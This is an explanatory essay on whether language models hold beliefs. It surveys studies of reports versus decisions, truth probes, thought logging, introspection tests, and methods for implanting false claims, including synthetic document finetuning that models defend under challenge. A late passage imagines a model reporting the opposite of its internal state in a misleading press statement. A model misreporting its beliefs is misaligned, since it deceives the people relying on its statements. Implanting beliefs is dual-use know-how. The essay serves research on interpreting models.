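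Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. Adding a second hidden number for each case made almost no difference, which suggests that one number captures most of what the answers have in common. Smolin and Wilder also fitted the formula to two domains and two of the three kinds of matched question, then applied it to the remaining domain and kind. For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate.

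A single reported probability also measured *z* well. For the best models, it recovered over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers. Performance here means the improvement over guessing, which has a concordance of 0.5. For example, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.9 and the report alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%.

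Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent stated threshold, but this difference mostly disappeared in the strongest models. In the bridge case, if the model declines the bet but diverts traffic when told to do so at a probability of 33.3% or more, its credence is probably not below one third. Something about bets, such as an aversion to losses, would better explain the refusal.

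Smolin and Wilder also ran the sufficiency test with *z* in place of a single report and found only small violations for capable models. But they inferred *z* partly from the same decisions, which makes the test easier to pass.

An interpretationist would look for results like these, since attributing one degree of belief to the model predicts its answers to quite different kinds of questions. But they don't show that *z* is a belief. Especially in weaker models, *z* could be something vaguer, such as how worrying a patient's profile sounds. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

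### Beliefs that form during reasoning

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text affects the probability they report. To measure how much, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five probabilities after each piece.

About half of the variation within a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. This would happen if, for example, one piece led to reports averaging 0.3 and another to reports averaging 0.5, with a typical spread of 0.1 around each average. Reports predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning, but reports that followed different reasoning still helped. These findings give some support to attributing part of the belief to the instance and part to the weights that all instances share. They come from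 only two models, neither among the strongest.

A researcher who takes a report from one conversation and a decision from another is comparing two instances of the model that may have reasoned their way to different views. Some of the mismatch between the report and the decision may be like a disagreement between two people with the same education.

Reasoning can change a decision without changing the facts a model reports. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, as it moved through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers stopped its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. In 682 cases where its preferred move changed, the accuracy of its reports about the grid changed in only 14.

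Okcu and colleagues then inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice of move was correct. The model always switched to that move when it had been giving a probability below 0.7 to the move it would otherwise have chosen, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move only 9.6% of the time. An observer who inferred the model's view of the grid from its moves could therefore be misled by a sentence that contained no new information about the grid.

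### When reports and decisions come apart

Other studies find larger gaps. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models estimated the probability of future events, then bet on the same events at a forecasting site's odds. If a model thinks an event has a probability of 0.7 and the site's odds imply 0.5, it should bet that the event will happen.

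The models bet on the side their reports favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time. They weren't just bad at betting, since every model except Gemma chose the right side on a fair coin toss. Their bets also stayed much the same when Pal and colleagues gave the models a different utility function, so the bets were consistent with one another but not with the reports.

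One possible explanation is that market odds are evidence. A model that reports 0.7 and then sees market odds that imply 0.9 has some reason to raise its estimate, whereas the odds offered on a fair coin give no reason to change an estimate. Pal and colleagues told the models to bet in line with their own beliefs, but seeing the odds may have changed those beliefs.

This explanation doesn't cover a second experiment, in which the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that always gave the right answer. A model should search more when it is less confident. Most did so to some extent, but for some combinations of model and confidence measure, confidence and searching were almost unrelated. In a third experiment, a user told the models that their answers were wrong. GPT-4o was fairly good at defending its confident answers and giving up its doubtful ones, while the Gemini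 models did no better than much smaller models.

Models that gave more accurate probabilities weren't reliably better at acting on them. Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both are probably partly right. The usual ways of measuring confidence may miss whatever guides the models' actions, or there may be no fixed internal confidence to measure.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar gap when models could decline to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, a model should answer only when its credence is above 0.8. The models' stated confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right, but they mostly kept answering even when penalties were high.

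Models also give imperfect accounts of the reasons for their decisions. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested eight versions of four models on choices between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages. Each option scored low, medium or high on four attributes, such as safety and effectiveness. Freedman and Toni used earlier choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. These weights predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute a model named as most important was the one that best explained its predicted choice only 61.0% of the time.

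In some of these mismatches, two attributes had nearly equal influence. But Freedman and Toni also tested 314 mismatches by removing an attribute from the options and asking the model to choose again. Removing the attribute identified by the weights changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, the models often gave a plausible reason that had less influence on the choice than another factor did. This doesn't show that the models misreported how likely anything was, since Freedman and Toni never asked them for a probability.

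### Do these findings conflict?

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they count different things as failures. Suppose a model accepts the bridge bet only when it reports a probability of at least one half, although the stated payoffs imply a threshold of one third. Smolin and Wilder estimate the threshold from the model's behaviour, so they would find this model highly predictable. Yamin and colleagues allow for any utilities, so the model would pass their monotonicity test. Pal and colleagues work out the best bet from the report and the stated utility function, so by their standard the model makes a mistake whenever it reports a probability between one third and one half.

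Okcu and colleagues measure a different gap, the value an agent loses by not making the best move given its estimated beliefs. They estimate those beliefs with *probes*, classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations, and infer what the agent values from its moves. On average, the gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after the model reasoned, even though the probes became less accurate about where the agent was. A result of this kind can't confirm or refute a claim about reported probabilities.

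Some of the disagreement is real, because a shifted threshold wouldn't explain why GPT-4o bet against its own reports more often than not. Pal and colleagues tested older models than the best ones in Smolin and Wilder's study, which found that coherence rises with capability. Pal and colleagues also found a moderate link between performance and consistency, so newer models would probably do better on the same bets. But Smolin and Wilder's one-off questions don't test whether a model acts on its confidence over a long task.

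Consistency between reports and decisions is also different from consistency among the reports. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.25 that a bridge is unsafe, and reports that inspectors would find a crack with probability 0.6 if it were unsafe and 0.2 if it were safe. By Bayes' theorem, finding a crack should raise the probability that the bridge is unsafe to (0.25 × 0.6)/(0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.5. If the model instead reports 0.7 after inspectors find a crack, and then closes the bridge, its new report is inconsistent with its earlier ones, but its decision may still fit the new report.

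*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while under others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on later tasks, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilities describe the world poorly. In the bridge example, 0.7 might be closer to the truth than 0.5 because the model's figures for cracks were wrong. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger and more capable models came closer to Bayes' theorem, but it tested only models without post-training.

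Yamin and colleagues tested whether models follow a related rule. If half of a group of patients smoke, and a model reports a probability of 0.3 for the smokers and 0.1 for the rest, it should report 0.2 for a patient whose smoking habits it doesn't know. The models usually broke this kind of rule by much more than a statistical predictor did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not always do well here. People break the rules of probability too, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs, so these failures are better evidence against precise credences than against beliefs in general.

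### Are a chatbot's actions only more words?

One objection to the studies of chatbots is that they compare some utterances with others, so they provide no independent check. When Mara says that a bridge is safe and then drives the long way round, her detour is a check on her words because she gives up ten minutes to take it and nobody asked her to describe it. A chatbot that outputs "Decline the bet" has produced another sentence. It loses nothing if the bet goes badly, and it may be writing what a cautious character would say. A novelist could make a character's opinions and bets agree perfectly without sharing any of the character's beliefs.

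The objection is strongest when the report and the decision come from the same conversation, because the model can read its earlier answer and write something that fits. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that the probabilities models gave in separate conversations often broke basic rules of probability, whereas stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. Pal and colleagues found that small models were more consistent when challenged if they had to state their confidence along with their first answer. This coherence may show only that a model sticks to what it has already written.

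When the outputs come from separate conversations, however, the model has no earlier answer to copy. If its reports and decisions still agree across hundreds of patients, a common source must explain the agreement. That source might be a belief, or it might be a consistent way of predicting what a doctor would write. A person's speech and actions also have a common source, the brain, but an observer still learns from comparing them because they could have disagreed. The models' reports and decisions could have disagreed too, and they often disagreed in weaker models.

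Agents that use tools partly answer the objection. A model that searches the web or moves through a grid still outputs text, but software carries out the instruction, and the result depends on what is really there. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still chose to move into it. The agent stayed where it was, regardless of what the model had written about the wall. These cases also show that an agent's moves don't automatically agree with its reports.

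Using a tool doesn't show what the model wants, though, so its actions can be as ambiguous as Mara's detour. An agent that moves into a wall might be following its last line of reasoning, trying something at random, or treating the test as a game in which mistakes don't matter. Watching the agent over a long period would help a researcher tell these possibilities apart.

Suppose an agent plans routes for a lorry firm and can check whether a bridge is open before it sends a driver. A check takes time, but sending a driver to a closed bridge is much worse for the firm. We also ask the agent separately how likely each bridge is to be open. If it mainly checks the bridges it reports real doubt about, and sends lorries without a check over those it reports as almost certainly open, its reports predict decisions it wasn't asked about. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found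 that several leading models became more overconfident about their chances of success as they worked through tasks with many steps, which is some reason to repeat this test throughout a long job.

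## Can looking inside a language model, or changing it, settle what it believes?

An agent that plans routes for a lorry firm may check the right bridges because it believes they could be closed, or because it has learned to write what a careful planner would write. It could produce the same outputs in either case. Researchers who have a model's weights can look further by recording the numbers the network computes, changing some of them and running the same conversation again, which nobody can do with Mara.

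### How a truth probe works

A *truth probe* is a classifier that takes a model's activations for a sentence and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Researchers hope the number will show how far the model takes the sentence to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe how to train one:

1. Collect sentences with known truth values, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false).
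2. Run each sentence through the model and record the activations at the last word, usually in a late layer. Information flows only forwards through the text, so the activations at "Rome" can't reflect what the rest of the sentence claims about Rome.
3. Adjust the probe until it outputs numbers near 1 for the true sentences and near 0 for the false ones.
4. Test it on sentences from a new subject.

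The simplest probes are *linear*. Suppose the activations for a sentence were just two numbers, 2 and −1 (real models have thousands). A probe with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5 computes 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 0.5 = 2, and converts this to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If we plot each sentence's activations as a point, the probe measures how far each point lies along one direction. Researchers call that direction a *truth direction* if true sentences lie further along it than false ones.

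In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small nonlinear neural networks as probes on a model from Facebook, using 6,084 statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions. Probes trained on five subjects did fairly well on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and their probes got between 69% and 97% of the statements right, depending on the subject and the layer. They then negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

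| Test sentences | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 81–83% right | 72–77% right |
| Negated sentences, when the probe had learned only from sentences without "not" | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated sentences, when it had also learned from the originals and from negated sentences on the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The probes that scored 37% must often have responded to a negated sentence much as they would have to the original. They had detected something that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not in the negated ones.

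Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) had tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method gives a probe pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", without indicating which is true. If the probe outputs *p*⁺ for the first and *p*⁻ for the second, training tries to reduce this penalty:

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is lowest when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, but it also means the outputs aren't credences. It gives outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 a penalty of 0.16, and outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 a penalty of only 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards extremes however unsure the model may be.

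Burns and colleagues' probes often got more than 80% of cases right, slightly more than the models did when asked directly. This raised the possibility that a model could represent a sentence as true while outputting that it was false. But when Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences and their negations, the probes got only 50–57% right. In two of the three layers tested, the probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Their scores averaged at least 0.97 for sentences without it and below 0.04 for sentences with it, although only about half of each kind were true.

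### Truth or common opinion?

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that better training sentences would probably produce better probes. Their more lasting objection is that a probe could pass all these tests and still detect something other than truth.

To label the training sentences, researchers need claims nobody seriously disputes. But nearly all such claims are also widely believed, easy to check online and common in textbooks. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would do as well on them as one that detected truth. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand. It may learn to recognise grass, and call a cow on a beach a camel. Mistaken labels are another problem. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts included the claim that humans have five senses, which is often said but not clearly true.

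Removing the labels doesn't help. The probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always 1, so a probe that detected "true and commonly believed" could perfectly satisfy the first term of Burns and colleagues' loss function.

The difference matters most when common opinion is wrong. Suppose every newspaper in the training text calls North Bridge safe, but the model has just processed an inspector's report of a serious crack. A probe that tracks common opinion may output 0.95 for "North Bridge is safe" even if the model now treats the bridge as dangerous.

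An accurate probe may also fail to show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by listening to an uncle who is always wrong. When the uncle predicts a rise, the forecaster predicts a fall. These forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. A probe is trained to make its own outputs accurate, so it may use a model's activations as the forecaster uses the uncle's predictions.

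### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), later proposed four requirements that an inner state should meet before researchers treat it as a belief: *accuracy* where the model ought to know the answer, *coherence*, *uniformity* across subjects, and *use* by the model to work out its output. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists the same four. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Coherence means, for example, that a high reading for "Paris is in France" should go with a low one for "Paris is not in France", and that rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change the reading. The method should also work for compound sentences.

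Azaria and Mitchell's probes did well on accuracy. They did fairly well on uniformity, since they worked on a subject they weren't trained on, but they failed on coherence when the sentences contained "not". Their scores don't show whether the model used what the probes detected.

To test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief, researchers have to change that state. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model recommends taking an umbrella rather than a newspaper in the rain. A researcher then shifts the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using those activations as a belief about umbrellas.

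Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) changed the activations that seemed to encode truth and checked how well the model then judged statements. Their work also gives some evidence against uniformity, since the truth direction could differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities, and probes for more complex sentences worked better in later layers. Herrmann and Levinstein think a method could still be uniform in the sense they require if it specified where to look for each kind of sentence.

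Herrmann and Levinstein connect the accuracy standard with Davidson's principle of charity, because a researcher has to assume that the model is right about obvious matters before she can identify its mistakes. On Lewis's view, she should instead expect the errors that a reasonable agent would make on the same evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein find this attractive in principle but hard to test. But their own standard is also limited, because researchers can't check a probe's accuracy on the kinds of question where they would most like to know what a model believes, such as whether humans have free will or whether Keynesian economics is broadly right.

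The four standards apply to a model at one time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable its beliefs should be during a conversation, when it may learn something new from the user. If a user mentions that North Bridge closed this morning and a probe's reading for "North Bridge is open" falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the model may have changed its belief, or the conversation may have moved the activations so that the probe's direction no longer separates true sentences from false ones. Retesting the probe on settled facts, such as the location of Paris, at the same point in the conversation would help a researcher tell which had happened.

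### Reading a model's thoughts

Truth probes work on one kind of attitude and on sentences that a researcher has chosen in advance. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets a more ambitious goal, which he calls *thought logging*: a system that would record all of a model's most relevant beliefs, goals and credences as they change. For the route planner, part of a log might read:

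- Goal: the lorry arrives by noon.
- Judgement (credence 0.8): North Bridge is open.
- Action: send the lorry over North Bridge.

Chalmers stresses that finding which concepts are active in a model isn't enough to show what it believes. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a model that believes a war has started is very different from one that wants a war.

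Existing methods provide parts of such a log. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they amplified it, the model kept writing about the bridge. But other bridges can also activate the feature, and its activation doesn't show whether the model believes the Golden Gate is safe. Feng and colleagues (2024) extracted whole propositions, such as "Greg lives in Italy", by detecting names and countries separately and then using another probe to detect which name the model had connected with which country. Their method covered only a few fixed types of proposition.

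Models that write out their reasoning already produce something like a log of their thoughts, but the text often misdescribes or omits what led to the answer. Chalmers expects thought logging to take decades of work. To avoid disputes about whether models have minds, he would let the log record *generalised* attitudes, a category broad enough that even a thermostat has the goal of reaching 70 degrees.

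### Installing a belief

Researchers can also try to give a model a belief and then check how much of its behaviour changes. An early method finds the activations most responsible for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and edits the network there so that it outputs "Rome". Chalmers reports that the edited model may then advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but may not name the Eiffel Tower when a prompt begins "Rome has a tower called". The edit changes more than that one completion, but less than we would expect if the model had come to believe the tower was in Rome.

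*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of implanting false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The 24 claims ranged from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity. The first method was a persuasive prompt, and the second was a direct edit to the network, as in the Eiffel Tower case. The third, *synthetic document finetuning*, continued the model's training on 40,000 invented news articles, textbooks and papers that assumed the claim was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

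The researchers tested whether each claim affected other tasks, whether the model maintained it when challenged, and whether the model's activations for it resembled those for true statements. One false claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. Besides asking about cakes, the researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs, since hotter ovens might wear out sooner.

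Direct editing did poorly on all three tests. Prompting affected related tasks, but the model often gave up the claim under pressure, and its activations for the claim still differed from those for facts it had learned in ordinary training. Training on synthetic documents usually worked on all three tests. These models mostly kept the claim when told that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles. They also kept it through four rounds of argument with another model, and often argued back.

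The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Either task alone would have suggested that the model had a clear belief. The grading may also have made some models look more decided than they were, because Slocum and colleagues left out answers that didn't clearly favour either version of the facts.

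### A belief about the self

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tried to instil a belief without stating it. They drew on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes what a person notices, how she explains events and whether she keeps trying. They trained six versions of each of ten models, each version on about 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, that fit one belief. The six beliefs were being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and their opposites.

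The models then took a questionnaire written by clinicians, with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. A model's answer was the reply to which it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. Some questions were of kinds that the training left out, such as how someone copes or what she remembers. On these, the models chose the reply matching a given belief 16.7% of the time on average before training, and training on that belief raised this by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

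The training also changed how models answered factual questions. Wu and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option to multiple-choice questions, then looked at the questions that both the "incapable" and "capable" versions of a model answered correctly without that option. In Qwen3-8B, the incapable version gave "I don't know" an average probability of 20.3%, compared with 3.6% for the capable version. Across five sets of models, the incapable version's average probability was 2.7 to 5.6 times the capable version's. The phrase appeared in only 4 of the incapable version's 343 training replies.

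To look for a source inside the model, Wu and colleagues measured how training on a belief changed the model's activations, then added the same change to a model without that training. At best, this shifted questionnaire answers 30–60% as much as training had.

Several results didn't fit the theory:

- Models trained on positive beliefs accepted unfavourable deals more often, although Wu and colleagues had predicted the opposite.
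- Models became no more likely to go along with a user's wrong answer.
- Stated confidence and giving up on hard problems depended mainly on whether the belief was negative, rather than on which belief it was.
- Training on "unlovable" raised the choice of "worthless" replies by 13.7 points and "unlovable" replies by only 9.5.

Two findings make it less clear that each model had acquired a belief about itself. Each model's judgements about other people, including one who never appeared in training, changed by about as much as its judgements about itself. When the researchers subtracted the score each reply got after the bare prompt "Say something.", the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief over similar ones. Much of the change therefore seems to be a readiness to write replies of a certain kind, whatever the situation. The effects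 on "I don't know" still show that the training did more than teach the models to complain about buses. A persona could explain both findings, especially since describing the character in a prompt reproduced most of the behavioural effects.

Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses and make no claim about experience. An interpretationist could count the change in factual answers as some evidence of a real belief, but would also have to weigh the failed predictions.

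### Can a model report what is inside it?

Researchers can check whether a model's reports about itself are right if they know what they have put into its activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers add a pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, while the model is answering. They tell the model that they may inject "thoughts" this way and ask whether it notices one. In control trials they inject nothing.

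Models sometimes correctly reported an injection and named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 did so for the capital letters, and it reported the injection before writing anything about capitals. Had it written about shouting first, it could have inferred the injection from its own text, much as Ryle thought people learn about themselves by watching what they say and do. But the model also called the thought "overly intense", which the paper suggests may be an embellishment that the prompt encouraged, so a report could be accurate in part and invented in part.

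A later study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), tells the model that half of the trials are controls. It grades separately whether the model detects an injection and whether it names the right concept, so a model that reports a thought about an unrelated subject gets no credit for identifying the injected concept.

The control trials are essential for judging whether a report is evidence of an injection. Suppose a model reports a thought in 20% of injection trials and 1% of control trials. If half the trials are controls, the probability that a report followed an injection is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%. If the model also reports a thought in 20% of control trials, that probability is only 50%, however vivid its description. Naming the right concept is stronger evidence than saying "yes", because the model is unlikely to guess correctly among many possible concepts.

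Even a perfect score would show only that a model can report some of its inner states. An injected concept isn't a belief, since a model that notices a thought about bridges may have no view on whether any bridge is safe. To test reports of belief in the same way, researchers could implant a claim in a model by training it on synthetic documents, then ask whether its view had recently changed. However, the model might have read about such experiments.

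### Does inner evidence escape Quine and Davidson?

Davidson's interpreter could observe only Kurt's behavior and surroundings, whereas Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about Karl. Chalmers points out that Lewis's thought experiment is close to a real task when the subject is a language model, because researchers can know nearly everything about its computations.

Evidence from inside a model can separate hypotheses that fit the same behaviour. Suppose two models both output that North Bridge failed its inspection. In the first, the state that researchers have identified with "passed" is active, but further processing reverses it when the prompt asks for a misleading press statement. In the second, nothing represents "passed". It would be reasonable to say that the first model is misreporting its belief and the second isn't. Behaviour alone might never reveal this difference if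 nobody tried the right prompt.

Evidence from inside a model can also help establish what a state represents, because researchers can check both what information the state carries and what it causes. In the Othello model, they changed the activations for a square with a black piece to match those for a white piece, and the model's moves then suited a board with a white piece there. Someone who saw only the moves would have had to guess that the model tracked the board.

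Quine's defenders can reply that assigning content to the state is itself interpretation. The researchers chose the training sentences, labelled them in their own language and assumed that the model was mostly right about them, just as Davidson's interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly right. Quine's shifted readings also apply inside the network. If a state carries the information that North Bridge is safe, it also carries the information that South Bridge is the stand-in of a safe bridge, since one is true whenever the other is. Interventions don't settle which reading is correct, because a critic can give the model's outputs shifted readings too.

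A representationalist might answer that a state represents whatever normally causes it, and that North Bridge, unlike the stand-in relation, actually affects inspectors and newspapers. But the state's causes include the bridge, the inspector's report and the words in the prompt, so this brings back Davidson's problem of which cause a belief is about. Chalmers himself finds it "tricky" to say whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. He adds that if content depends on a system's surroundings, as many philosophers think, researchers can't determine it from the network alone. The word "water" could refer to different things in two networks with identical weights if the people who wrote their training text lived among different liquids.

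Researchers still gain from looking inside a model, despite these replies. Whether a model is hiding an answer or doesn't have one is usually a question of underdetermination, and evidence from inside the model can settle it to the extent that the probes are sound. Quine's indeterminacy remains, but it applies equally to Mara and doesn't affect whether a driver should trust a statement about North Bridge.

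Slocum and colleagues know which documents their model learned the inverse cube law from, and they can inspect every weight, but they have watched it use the law in one task and reject it in another. A better probe might find a single stored judgment about the law. If there is none, the model resembles Schwitzgebel's Juliet, who sincerely says one thing and expects another, and the most accurate account of what it believes would describe when it relies on the law and when it doesn't.
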